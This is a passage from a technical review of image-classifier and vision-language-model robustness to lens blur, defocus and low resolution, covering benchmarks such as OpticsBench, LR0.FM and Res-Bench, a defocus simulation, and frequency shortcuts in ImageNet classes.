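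Tau counts a swap between two nearly equal networks as heavily as a swap between the best and the worst, so a low tau can overstate how much two rankings disagree. The smaller ImageNet-100 experiment, which compared five networks, suggests that this matters. At severity 3, each of the four aberration tests ordered nine of the ten pairs of networks as the disk did. The pairs that swapped were at most about a point apart under the disk, while the best network, ResNet-101, led by at least 7 points in every test.

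This doesn't overturn the result from the 70 networks, because five networks with no special augmentation are a much narrower group, while the 70 also differ in how they were trained. It does suggest that, among broadly similar networks, tests with the disk will identify one that is clearly best but won't reliably rank two that are close.

### Training on lens blur

For the blur-trained column, Müller and colleagues blurred each training photograph with a random kernel from OpticsBench at severity 3 and mixed the result with the original:

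training image = (1 − p) × original + p × blurred

The value of p was random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the network's input ranged from sharp to fully blurred photographs. Accuracy on sharp photographs barely changed, rising by up to 1 point in three of the five networks and falling by about 2 points in the other two.

The gains on the aberration tests are large, but those tests use the same kernels as the training. The disk kernel was not used in training, and DenseNet-161 gained 18 points on it, compared with about 29 on the training kernels. Across the five networks, the gain on the disk at severity 3 was between 47% and 80% of the average gain on the training kernels. The shortfall shows that kernel shape matters, as the researchers conclude, but most networks still kept well over half of the benefit on the disk. This agrees with what Vasiljevic and colleagues saw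 when they trained on camera shake and tested on defocus.

Dodge and Karam, and later Gao and colleagues, found that training on blur did not improve accuracy on noisy images. Here it did, raising DenseNet-161's accuracy on middle-severity Gaussian noise from 10% to 25% and EfficientNet's from 9% to 24%, though MobileNet gained only 4 points. The results may differ because the earlier teams fine-tuned networks that were already trained, while these networks were given blurred images throughout training. Nobody has isolated the effect of that difference.

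OpticsBench is still a simulation, and a severe one. Müller and colleagues say that real kernels would be smaller and that theirs are an upper bound for a whole photograph. They are right, since the strongest disk is 20 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which corresponds to about 360 pixels in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide. But small objects can be blurred this much once they are enlarged. If a driving system crops out a pedestrian 40 pixels tall and enlarges the crop to 224, a blur less than 4 pixels wide in the original becomes 20 pixels wide at the network's input.

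### Blur that changes with distance

ImageNet-C's defocus test and OpticsBench both apply the same blur kernel across the whole picture. With a real lens, blur varies with distance and from the centre of the frame to the corners. If a camera focuses on the fence behind a dog, the dog is blurred and the fence is sharp. Uniform blur can't imitate that, and the sharp fence might well mislead a network. The 2022 benchmark *3D Common Corruptions* includes near-focus and far-focus tests to cover such cases.

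How much blur varies with distance depends on the camera. Beyond a certain distance from the lens, called the hyperfocal distance, further changes in distance hardly affect the blur. Müller and colleagues put it at several metres for car cameras, so one blur kernel is a fair approximation for most of a road scene. Lee, Kim and Cho (2026) note in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* that serious defocus in phone pictures typically appears with objects closer than 30 centimetres.

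Lee and colleagues have built probably the most thorough simulation of defocus to date. They traced rays through 700 published designs for photographic lenses, each with several glass elements, to calculate a blur kernel for any distance and any position in the frame. They wanted training pictures for deblurring networks, but their results also bear on what a realistic classification test would need.

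To blur a photograph, they first estimate the distance of every pixel with another neural network. They cut the scene into layers whose blur differs by less than a pixel, blur each layer with its own kernel, and stack them from back to front:

result = blurred layer + (1 − blurred mask) × everything behind it

The mask is 1 where the layer contains something and 0 elsewhere. Blurring the mask lets an out-of-focus foreground object fade gradually into the background, as in a photograph.

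Lee and colleagues also blur at an earlier stage of the camera's processing than most experiments do. An ordinary image file stores brightness on a curve rather than in proportion to the light, so averaging the stored values doesn't average the light. The problem is clearest with bright lamps, which may be many times brighter than the largest value a file can hold and which swell into large bright patches in a real out-of-focus photograph. They therefore convert each picture back to values proportional to light, brighten the parts that had hit the limit, apply the blur, add sensor noise, and then convert the result to an ordinary image.

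They then left out one part at a time, retrained a deblurring network and tested it on real defocused photographs from the RealDOF collection. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, which is higher when the output is closer to a sharp photograph of the same scene.

| Training simulation | PSNR on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 24.74 |
| One kernel per picture | 24.54 |
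| No camera processing | 23.49 |
| Gaussian in place of lens kernels | 22.34 |

Variation with distance mattered least, though without it the network left visible flaws at the edges between near and far objects. The training pictures were crops 384 pixels wide, which presumably contain less variation in distance than whole photographs, so the effect may be larger than the measured 0.2 decibels. Replacing the lens kernels with Gaussians did the most harm, equivalent to about 74% more squared error.

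### Disk, Gaussian or lens-specific?

This last result seems to conflict with *Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices*, which defends the Gaussian model of blur. The paper argues that light is a wave and that daylight mixes many wavelengths. Each wavelength has its zeros and reversals at different stripe spacings, so they partly cancel when the wavelengths are added. The pixels also can't record the finest ripples. The result is a smooth bell-shaped curve, which a Gaussian fits with an average error of less than 1%.

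But the calculation covers only blur circles up to 7 pixels wide and objects within 10% of the focus distance. It leaves out every aberration except defocus and includes no experiment. The 1% figure was also one of the criteria for counting a camera setting as a success. Of 1,225 settings, 157 met all the criteria, which also covered pixel size, focal length and blur width. The error is an average over frequencies up to one cycle per pixel, twice the frequency of the finest pattern that a pixel grid can hold.

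The blur circle is 7 pixels wide on the sensor, but shrinking a 4,000-pixel photograph to 224 pixels reduces it to 0.4 pixels, too small to affect any classifier. Even if the theory is sound, it may have little to do with the blurs that cause errors, except when a system classifies small crops at full resolution.

Whether the blur kernel is a disk or a Gaussian seems to matter little for classification, since VGG-16 scored almost the same on a disk and a Gaussian of matching width. In deblurring, switching between the two did a lot of harm, even though Lee and colleagues matched their Gaussians to the blur circle by the same rule. A deblurring network has to undo the kernel, so it depends on the kernel's shape, while a classifier only needs enough image detail to remain.

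The best kernel would be one measured from the camera itself, but measuring it takes point lights or known patterns at many distances, and the result applies to only one lens at one setting. Pairs of real blurred and sharp test photographs are also hard to make. The usual method is to photograph a still scene twice, with a wide and a narrow lens opening. Lee and colleagues show that the two pictures often differ in brightness, that things move between them, and that the supposedly sharp one can still be slightly out of focus.

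Even so, such pairs give the cleanest measurement of what real defocus does to a vision system. Lee and colleagues ran Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM 2), a network from Meta that outlines objects, on both pictures of each RealDOF pair. The overlap between its outlines on the sharp and blurred photographs averaged 0.769, where 1 is a perfect match. Deblurring first with a network trained on simplified blur lowered the overlap slightly, to 0.761. A network trained on real pairs from one camera raised it to 0.867, and one trained on the lens simulation raised it to 0.871.

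SAM 2's outlines on the blurred picture are scored against its own outlines on the sharp one, and outlining an object with blurred edges is harder than naming it. But the blur came from a real lens, and training on the simplified simulation did not prepare the deblurring network for it.

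## Vision-language models on images of 16 to 128 pixels

A subject far from the camera loses detail even through a perfect lens, because it covers only a few pixels. Surveillance footage and satellite photographs contain many such subjects. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) measured how this loss affects vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They tested 66 models from ten families, including CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, on 15 datasets covering everyday objects, pet breeds, aircraft types, textures and land seen from space.

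A vision-language model has one network for images and another for text. Training adjusts both so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To sort photographs of food, you write a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of pizza, a type of food", and the text network turns each phrase into a list. The model then picks the class whose list best matches the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on the dataset it is sorting. For ImageNet, Pathak and colleagues averaged 80 phrasings per class, including one that begins "a low resolution photo of" and so already makes some allowance for poor pictures.

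Each test picture was shrunk to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels and then enlarged to the model's usual input size, often 224 pixels. The results are described as pixelated, but they look more blurred than blocky because the interpolation was smooth (bicubic).

Reducing a 224×224-pixel image to 16×16 cuts the number of brightness values per colour channel from 50,176 to 256. Each new pixel is as wide as 14 original ones, so the finest pattern the smaller image can show repeats every 28 original pixels, or eight times across the image. ImageNet-C's most severe pixelation test reduces images only to 56×56 pixels.

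The table shows top-1 accuracy averaged over the 15 datasets. All three models are vision transformers with about 150 million adjustable numbers, or parameters.

| Picture width | Finest pattern, in original pixels | EVA-CLIP | MetaCLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 2 | 69.6% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| 128 | 3.5 | 68.8% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| 64 | 7 | 65.2% | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| 32 | 14 | 53.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
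| 16 | 28 | 28.1% | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Pathak and colleagues say in some places that accuracy starts to decline at 64 pixels, and in others that it starts below 64. In the table, accuracy is already 4 to 7 points lower at 64 pixels, and it falls steeply below that. These transformers cut their input into patches 16 pixels wide. When an image only 16 pixels wide is enlarged to the input size, each patch covers little more than one original pixel, so it contains a colour and perhaps a slight gradient.

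The threshold depends on both the model and the images. On average, CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps 93% of its accuracy on full-size images at 128 pixels, 70% at 64 and 10% at 16.

The effect of low resolution also depends on the task. On photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, EVA-CLIP identified the right breed 82.5% of the time at 32 pixels and 51.8% at 16. At 16 pixels, its top five predictions included the right breed 84.7% of the time, against 13.5% for random guessing, so colour and rough outline must narrow down the breed considerably. Across all 66 models, Caltech101's everyday objects were among the least affected, ImageNet was in the middle, and the worst affected included ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

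### A robustness score that rewards failure

To compare models that start from different accuracies, researchers often use relative robustness, the share of accuracy that survives:

relative robustness = accuracy at low resolution ÷ accuracy at full size

Relative robustness is misleading when a model barely works even at full size. One version of ALBEF, trained on only 4 million image-text pairs, identified 2.7% of aircraft at full size and 1% at 16 pixels, which is what guessing would get with 100 types of aircraft. Yet its relative robustness was 37%, among the highest scores on that dataset.

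Pathak and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the score when full-size accuracy is close to chance:

corrected robustness = relative robustness × (1 − exp(−200E²))

Here E is full-size accuracy minus chance accuracy. In the ALBEF example, E is 0.017, so the factor in brackets is 0.056, which lowers the score from 37% to 2.1%. For a model that identifies half the aircraft, the factor is almost exactly 1.

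The correction depends only on a model's accuracy at full size. EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, has ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. A model whose accuracy fell from 60% to 10% would be guessing at random, but its corrected robustness would still be 17%. Another version of ALBEF scored 17.4% on EuroSAT at full size and 17.3% at 16 pixels, and the correction lowers its robustness only from 99% to 66%.

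Averaging over datasets causes a second problem, which is that some datasets have very little effect on a model's overall rank. Pathak and colleagues ranked the 66 models by their average robustness and compared that ranking with the ranking on each dataset, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.99 for ImageNet but only 0.26 for EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. They proposed weighted aggregated robustness (WAR) instead, which weights each dataset using values that a computer search chose to improve these correlations. WAR raised the correlation for EuroSAT to 0.49 and for ImageNet-A from 0.56 to 0.68, while the average over all datasets fell from 0.89 to 0.87.

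EuroSAT, ImageNet-A and the aircraft dataset together account for 62% of the total weight in WAR, while four other datasets account for about 0.2% each. Pathak and colleagues warn that WAR may not reflect a model's true robustness and is better suited to comparing models.

### Size, data and training

Pathak and colleagues found that larger models are generally more robust, but at 16 pixels the ranking can depend on the score used. On a simple average, CLIP's large transformer keeps 25.7% of its accuracy, and a smaller one with about a third of the parameters keeps 21.0%. On WAR, the smaller model scores higher, with 19.9 against 18.2. At 32 pixels the larger model does better on both scores.

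For CLIP, the type of network matters more than its size. Its biggest ResNet, with 623 million parameters, keeps 12% of its accuracy at 16 pixels, while the smaller transformer, with 150 million, keeps 21%. Both were trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs. WAR ranks the two models in the same order as the simple average does.

More training data did not reliably help. SigLIP was trained on 10 billion image-text pairs and M2-Encoder on 6 billion, yet both did worse than several models trained on far less data. Models trained on DataComp-1B generally beat those trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pairs. Pathak and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity, but list as a limitation that they did not analyse the datasets in detail. DataComp-1B may simply contain more small or blurred pictures, in which case models trained on it would have seen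 more images like the low-resolution test images.

The finding that fine-tuning lowers robustness is weaker. It concerns ALBEF and BLIP, whose fine-tuned versions did worse on EuroSAT and the aircraft dataset, but these models are poor at both tasks even with full-size images. The ALBEF and BLIP versions closest to chance identify only 3 to 7% of aircraft, so a few lucky guesses more or less can change the ratio a lot.

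Models that expect larger inputs were also less robust. On 32-pixel images, CLIP's large transformer kept 63.4% of its accuracy in the version with 224-pixel inputs and 61.1% in the version with 336-pixel inputs. The larger input stretches each original pixel to a width of 10.5 input pixels instead of 7. VGG-16 showed the same weakness much more strongly when enlargement widened the blur in its input.

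### Early and late layers

Pathak and colleagues compared the activity of EVA-CLIP's layers on small and full-size images. The activity differed most in the early layers and became more similar towards the end of the network. Dodge and Karam had seen the opposite in VGG-16, where blur barely changed the first layer's activity but greatly changed the last layer's.

The design of the first layer may explain part of this. VGG-16's first filters are 3 pixels wide, and in most of a photograph an area that small looks much the same after a mild blur. EVA-CLIP's first layer processes 16-pixel patches, which can lose all their texture when the image shrinks.

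Training may explain the rest. EVA-CLIP was trained on web images, which probably included many small and blurred ones, so its later layers may already respond similarly to poor and good pictures of a dog. VGG-16 developed the same pattern after Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned it on blurred photographs.

EVA-CLIP's average accuracy still falls to 28.1% at 16 pixels despite the similarity in its late layers, so the remaining differences must be enough to move many pictures from one class to another. When Pathak and colleagues plotted the model's final features for the food photographs, the classes overlapped at 32 and 16 pixels.

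### The LR-TK0 remedy

Since the early layers differed most, Pathak and colleagues tried to correct the model's activity from the first layer onward. A transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. Their method, LR-TK0, learns a correction for each patch position and adds it to the token before every block of layers. The original model's parameters stay frozen, and the corrections add about 3% more.

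The researchers trained the corrections on pictures from an image generator, which made 30 for each of 7,000 captions. They shrank copies of these pictures to random sizes between 16 and 128 pixels. The original model processed only the full-size pictures, while the corrected model processed both versions. Training adjusted the corrected model to bring its final features closer to the original's. This required no class labels and none of the 15 test datasets.

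| Average accuracy, before → after | 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 28.1 → 31.3% | 53.5 → 54.1% | 65.2 → 64.8% | 69.6 → 69.0% |
| MetaCLIP | 23.4 → 30.2% | 47.0 → 51.0% | 62.9 → 62.6% | 69.4 → 67.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 24.8 → 27.4% | 49.8 → 49.9% | 63.6 → 63.4% | 70.4 → 69.8% |

The gains at 16 pixels are consistent but small, between 6% and 15% of what each model had lost. EVA-CLIP improved most on flower species, by 6.2 points, and almost as much on pet breeds. The corrections are the same for every picture, so they can only change how the model responds to blurred input in general, not restore details such as the stripes on a particular cat.

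Corrections helped less when they began at a later block, and Pathak and colleagues take this as support for their layer comparison. But a later start also means fewer corrections, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of position. When they instead retrained the last four blocks of EVA-CLIP on the generated pictures, the model kept an average of 31% of its accuracy at 16 pixels, down from 38%.

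Super-resolution, in which a network adds plausible detail while enlarging a picture, did worse than plain enlargement. In a comparison with slightly different cropping, EVA-CLIP scored 25.0% at 16 pixels with plain enlargement, 20.9% with the best of five super-resolution methods and 8.8% with the worst. LR-TK0 raised the score from 25.0% to 28.4%.

### Small pictures and small objects

*LR0.FM* enlarges every picture before classifying it, so objects appear at their normal size. Many networks can also take a small picture without enlarging it, but this adds a second problem, because the objects are then smaller than those the network usually saw in training. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) showed that this mismatch exists even in ordinary ImageNet tests.

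In training, software usually cuts a random region from each photograph and resizes it to 224 pixels. A region half as wide as the photograph makes everything in it look twice as large. In testing, the software takes most of the photograph, so nothing gets this magnification:

size in testing ÷ size in training = s × 256/224

Here s is the width of the random region as a share of the photograph's width, which varies from 0.28 to 1. Touvron and colleagues calculate that the ratio averages about 0.80, so the test picture should be about 1.25 times as wide, or 280 pixels, to make objects as large as they were in training. This fits the results well, as a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at 224 pixels and 78.4% at 288, its best size. When they replaced the random regions with crops of fixed size, most of the benefit of larger test pictures disappeared.

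They then trained ResNet-50s at several image sizes and tested each model at several sizes, without enlarging the small images. The figures are top-1 accuracies on ImageNet.

| Trained at | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 | Tested at 224 | Tested at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 63.2% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 23.8% |
| 128 pixels | 48.3% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 69.6% |
| 224 pixels | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
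| 384 pixels | 12.6% | 48.0% | 70.5% | 78.2% |

The network trained at 224 pixels lost 47.6 points when the pictures shrank to 64. A network trained at 64 pixels scored 33.8 points higher on the same small pictures, so at least 71% of the loss came from the mismatch with training. Missing detail explains at most the remaining 14 points or so, and perhaps less, because a network also does far less computation on a small input. A mismatch also lowers scores when the pictures get larger. The network trained at 64 pixels (first row) drops from 63.2% to 23.8% at 384 pixels, even though the larger pictures contain much more detail.

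The mismatch comes from how the network averages features as well as from apparent size. A ResNet-50 ends by averaging a grid of features, which is 7 × 7 for a 224-pixel input but 2 × 2 for a 64-pixel one. Averages over fewer positions are more extreme, and the share that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. Retraining only the last layers to adjust for this change raised accuracy at 64 pixels from 29.4% to 41.7%. The remaining gap of more than 20 points is presumably because the filters were trained to detect larger objects.

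*Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) supports this account. In its experiments, accuracy at the lowest resolution dropped less when the difference in apparent size between training and testing was reduced.

Classifiers lose much less accuracy on small pictures if the software enlarges them first. CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 70% of its accuracy on 64-pixel pictures enlarged to its normal input size, while Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 38% on 64-pixel pictures used directly. The networks differ in training and in test data, so the comparison is rough. Enlarging also widens the blur, so the best input size has to balance this harm against the benefit of a larger picture, as it did for VGG-16.

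### Networks trained on small images

Some networks trained and tested only on small images classify them very accurately. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) cites an accuracy of 96.11% on CIFAR-10 for a CNN called a Wide ResNet. That is far above EVA-CLIP's 53.5% average at 32 pixels, but CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes and its objects usually fill most of the frame.

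Blur can still greatly reduce the accuracy of such a network. Cavey and colleagues trained a smaller CNN that scored 86.92% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When they blurred the test images with a Gaussian of σ = 1, its accuracy fell to 31%. Relative to image width, this blur is equivalent to σ = 7 in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

Cavey and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and blurred images, increasing the share of blurred images over time. With training blur of σ = 1, accuracy came within 3 points of the original 86.92% at every blur level they tested. Missing detail therefore explains very little of the 56-point drop. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same blur lowered accuracy by only 7 points for a network not trained on blurred images, presumably because thick strokes stay recognizable under blur better than photographed objects do.

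LR-TK0 recovers at most 15% of the loss at 16 pixels, but it leaves nearly all of the model unchanged. Given the CIFAR-10 result, some of the remaining loss may also be recoverable. Training an entire vision-language model on small images would give a better estimate of how much.

### Multimodal assistants

Newer multimodal models answer questions about a picture in words instead of matching it to a list of classes. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 questions with high-resolution images and resized each image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. It tested eight models, all of which later models have overtaken.

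| Accuracy | 112 pixels | 224 pixels | 448 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0% | 48.2% | 57.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 47.4% | 51.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 44.5% | 53.2% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0% | 48.9% | 51.5% | 53.8% |

The averages combine skills that depend on image size to very different degrees. For questions about the overall content of an image, a straight line fitted to the results rises only from 72% at 112 pixels to 74% at 1,344. For reading text, the line rises from 30% to 76%. Letters are small and distinguished by thin strokes, so text is likely to become unreadable first as images shrink.

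The flat line for overall content may partly reflect guessing, because a few coarse clues can suggest the rest of a typical scene. Li and colleagues removed questions that two models could answer without any image, but a model could still guess well from a patch of sand or sky. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested models on generated pictures of unlikely scenes, such as a small boat in a bathroom. Even with images 1,024 pixels wide, the best model scored only about 60%, compared with 96% for people. Such scenes would make a harder test at low resolution than ordinary ones.

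*MM-OptBench* (2026) tests a task that depends on exact information. In each of its 780 problems, a model must turn material that includes images into a mathematical optimization problem. Three models, including Qwen3-VL-Plus, averaged 16.1% with the original images, 16.8% with images at 80% of their width and height, 11.0% at 40%, and 2.4% at 20%. As with zero-shot classification, accuracy did not fall after a modest reduction in image size but was nearly all lost after a severe one.

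Some vision-language models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, process images at their original size, so shrinking an image reduces both its detail and the number of patches, and therefore tokens. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues surrounded small images with blank pixels. Padding a 448-pixel image to 896 pixels raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 53.2% to 55.3%, and padding it to 1,344 pixels lowered it to 52.5%. With 1,200 questions, differences this small could be partly due to chance, so the number of patches seems to matter little on its own.

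Super-resolution helped here, unlike in *LR0.FM*. Using it to double the size of 224-pixel images raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%. A 224-pixel image gives the network much more information than a 16-pixel one. But Li and colleagues compared super-resolution, which makes objects twice as large, only with padding, which leaves them the same size. Plain enlargement might have produced some of the same gain.

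## Which classes depend on fine detail

Blur and low resolution reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Some classes, such as two species of sparrow or two versions of the same airliner, differ only in fine detail. Others, such as zebras, have a distinctive shape, but the network may have learned to rely on their texture instead.

### Close relatives

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts ImageNet's 1,000 classes into groups whose members an untrained person could reasonably confuse. Only 74 classes belong to no group. On ordinary photographs, mix-ups within a group, such as a French horn labelled as a cornet, account for up to 88% of the errors on living things and up to 50% of those on man-made objects. If blur removes the small differences between classes in the same group, accuracy should fall most on animals and plants.

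*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) gives results for bird species and aircraft variants under three strengths of Gaussian blur, numbered 1, 3 and 5. In the "classifier" rows, a simple classifier picks the class from the model's image features. In the other rows, the model answers multiple-choice questions.

| Accuracy | Sharp | Blur 1 | Blur 3 | Blur 5 |
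|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Qwen2.5-VL, classifier | 85.6% | 85.6% | 79.9% | 70.5% |
| Birds, InternVL3, classifier | 69.4% | 68.9% | 54.4% | 40.0% |
| Aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL, classifier | 62.1% | 62.1% | 59.5% | 55.1% |
| Birds, Qwen2.5-VL, questions | 74.0% | 72.9% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Birds, InternVL3, questions | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 55.5% |
| Aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL, questions | 94.8% | 93.8% | 87.7% | 80.8% |

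With the classifier, InternVL3 loses 29 points on birds under the strongest blur, while Qwen2.5-VL loses only 15. Qwen2.5-VL still gets the species right in 70% of the blurred pictures, so most of them must contain enough detail to identify the bird. Much of InternVL3's loss therefore comes from the model rather than from missing detail, even though the task seems to depend entirely on small markings. Accuracy on pet breeds also fell surprisingly little in *LR0.FM*.

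The classifier loses only 7 points on aircraft variants, perhaps because many of them differ in length or engine position, which are mostly still visible after blurring. But on true-or-false questions about the same aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL drops from 89.6% to 61.7%, not far above guessing. Evidently the image features keep most of the useful detail, but the model fails to use it in its answers.

### Comparing the spectra of classes

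To find out when a network uses detail it could do without, it helps to know what sets each class apart. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, compared the average spectra of the classes in ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They took the strength of every stripe pattern in every photograph and averaged it over each class. At each frequency, they then scored a class against all the others:

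score of class i = Σ sign(average strength in i − average strength in j), over every other class j

The sign is +1 if class i is stronger, −1 if it is weaker and 0 if the two classes are equal. With ten classes, the score runs from −9 to +9. Here is the calculation for three classes with invented strengths.

| Stripe spacing | Zebra | Ship | Hummingbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 50, score 0 | 60, score +2 | 40, score −2 |
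| 8 pixels | 30, score +2 | 20, score 0 | 8, score −2 |
| 4 pixels | 12, score +2 | 6, score 0 | 2, score −2 |

At a spacing of 8 pixels, the zebra has a higher strength than both the ship and the hummingbird, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2. At 32 pixels, its strength is higher than one and lower than the other, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. The score ignores the size of each difference, so a zebra strength of 21 at 8 pixels would also have scored 2.

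In the real photographs, zebras have unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies. Hummingbirds have unusually low energy at almost every frequency, probably because photographers tend to capture them against a smooth, out-of-focus background. Blur lowers the energy of any photograph, so a network that associates low energy with hummingbirds might misclassify blurred pictures of other things as hummingbirds. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

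Researchers tested how quickly a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, learns each class. During the first 1,200 training steps, they ran it on low-pass and high-pass versions of the photographs. Its "zebra" guesses were generally right more often than its other guesses, and it found a larger share of the hummingbirds than of most other classes. They conclude that the network learns these two classes fastest. The evidence for hummingbirds is weaker, because a network that guesses "hummingbird" too often will also find most of them.

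In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues generated four sets of artificial 32 × 32 images, each with four classes. In each set, one class contained frequencies from only one band, which differed between sets. The network always learned that class first, even when its band was the highest. Networks seem to learn first from the frequencies that best separate the classes, whether coarse or fine.

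### Finding a frequency shortcut

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to assign a class, whatever else the image shows. To look for one, Wang and colleagues removed each frequency on its own from all the photographs of a class and measured how much the network's loss increased. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, grows as the network gives the right class less probability. They treated the 5% of frequencies whose removal increased the loss most as the class's dominant frequencies.

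Next, they filtered all 500 test photographs, including those of the other nine classes, to keep only these dominant frequencies. The true-positive rate is the share of the class's own photographs that the network still labels correctly. If it stays high, the 5% is enough to recognize the class. The false-positive rate is the share of the other photographs that the network now assigns to the class. If it is also high, these frequencies lead the network to the class even when the photograph shows something else. Wang and colleagues count a class as having a shortcut when both rates are high.

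The table shows the results for the ResNet-18. Its last column comes from a later search, described below.

| Class | True positives, all frequencies | True positives, dominant 5% | False positives, dominant 5% | True positives, 5% from joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% | 70% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% | 76% |
| Hummingbird | 94% | 40% | 2.0% | 52% |
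| Frog | 84% | 14% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Airliner | 96% | 8% | 0.4% | 88% |
| Truck | 96% | 6% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Ox | 92% | 2% | 3.1% | 90% |
| Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.4% | 26% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues identify shortcuts for zebra and container ship. With only the zebra frequencies left, the network recognized 40 of the 50 zebras. It also labelled 53 of the other 450 photographs as zebras, compared with one when given the full pictures. The hummingbird result is weaker on both measures, so an unusual spectrum doesn't guarantee a strong shortcut.

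Which classes had shortcuts depended on the training. With *AugMix*, the true-positive rate fell to 16% for zebra but rose to 88% for container ship. Training on repainted photographs produced a shortcut for Siamese cats with a true-positive rate of 98%, but the network also labelled 55% of all the other photographs as Siamese cats. The label therefore looks more like a default answer for pictures with almost nothing in them than a sign of recognition.

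### Searching for frequencies together

Removing one frequency at a time can miss a shortcut. If two frequencies carry the same clue, the network can still classify images correctly using one when the other is removed, so both look unimportant. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) therefore tested combinations of frequencies in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*

The search divides the frequency spectrum into large square patches and draws many random selections, each containing 60% of the patches. The network classifies photographs filtered to keep only the frequencies in each selection, and the selections with the lowest loss for a class go on to the next stage. The next stage uses smaller patches and again keeps 60% of what was left. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The search takes about nine days for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared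 with an estimated 354 days for the older method.

On ImageNet-10, the newer method found strong shortcuts, which the 2025 paper defines as a true-positive rate of at least 60%, for six classes: airliner, Siamese cat, ox, frog, zebra and container ship. The rate for ox rose from 2% with the older method to 90%, and the rate for airliner rose from 8% to 88%. Repeated runs on CIFAR-10 selected different frequencies but left similar-looking textures, so a shortcut seems to be a kind of pattern rather than a fixed list of frequencies.

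Strong shortcuts were rarer among the full 1,000 classes. At the 60% threshold, the search found 16 for ResNet-18, 18 for ResNet-50, 30 for the transformer ViT-B and 88 for CCT, a compact transformer with convolutional first layers. These counts may be too low, because Wang and colleagues shortened the search to save time.

The counts may also be too high, because the 2025 definition no longer includes the false-positive rate. At the 90% threshold, the only ResNet-18 class left was "window screen". The network recognized 66% of complete window-screen photographs and 94% of the filtered ones, which had lost 95% of their frequencies. This is probably because a picture built from a few stripe patterns looks like a window screen whatever it originally showed. The false-positive rate would show whether the network also mislabels other filtered pictures as window screens.

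### When the shortcut is missing

A shortcut does no harm as long as new photographs contain it. To see what happens when they don't, the 2023 team collected 70 pictures for each of ten related classes, in styles such as cartoon, painting, sketch and toy. Horses replaced zebras because they have nearly the same shape but no stripes. Fishing vessels replaced container ships, which have similar textures.

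The ResNet-18 matched 36.7% of these pictures to the related class on average, but only 2.9% of the horses (2 of 70). The other five networks matched between 0% and 5.7% of the horses, so larger networks and altered training photographs didn't solve the problem. The test is a little unfair, because a network that doesn't label a horse "zebra" is right in a sense, though with only ten classes available, most people would surely pick zebra. The same team found that a person in zebra-patterned clothes was labelled "zebra" with high confidence.

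Wang and colleagues also argue that shortcuts can make a network look better than it is when new pictures contain them too. They say this is why fishing vessels and tabby cats (the stand-ins for Siamese cats) score above average. Fishing vessels score above average in five of the six networks, but tabby cats do so in only one, by less than half a point.

The 2025 study compared classes with and without shortcuts on larger test sets. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and toys with little natural texture, the classes with shortcuts did worse than the others. On ImageNet-C they generally did better, but they had also done better on ordinary photographs, so they may just be easier classes. The published ImageNet-C averages combine blur with noise, weather and other corruptions. A network with many shortcuts can evidently still be fairly robust. CCT had the most shortcuts of the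 four networks, yet it scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, against 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Shortcuts that survive blur

Whether a shortcut makes a class vulnerable to blur depends on the shortcut's frequencies. A blur that nearly erases a shortcut made of fine stripes may barely affect one made of broad stripes. The dominant 5% of frequencies can come from anywhere in the spectrum, so a class with a shortcut is not necessarily vulnerable to blur.

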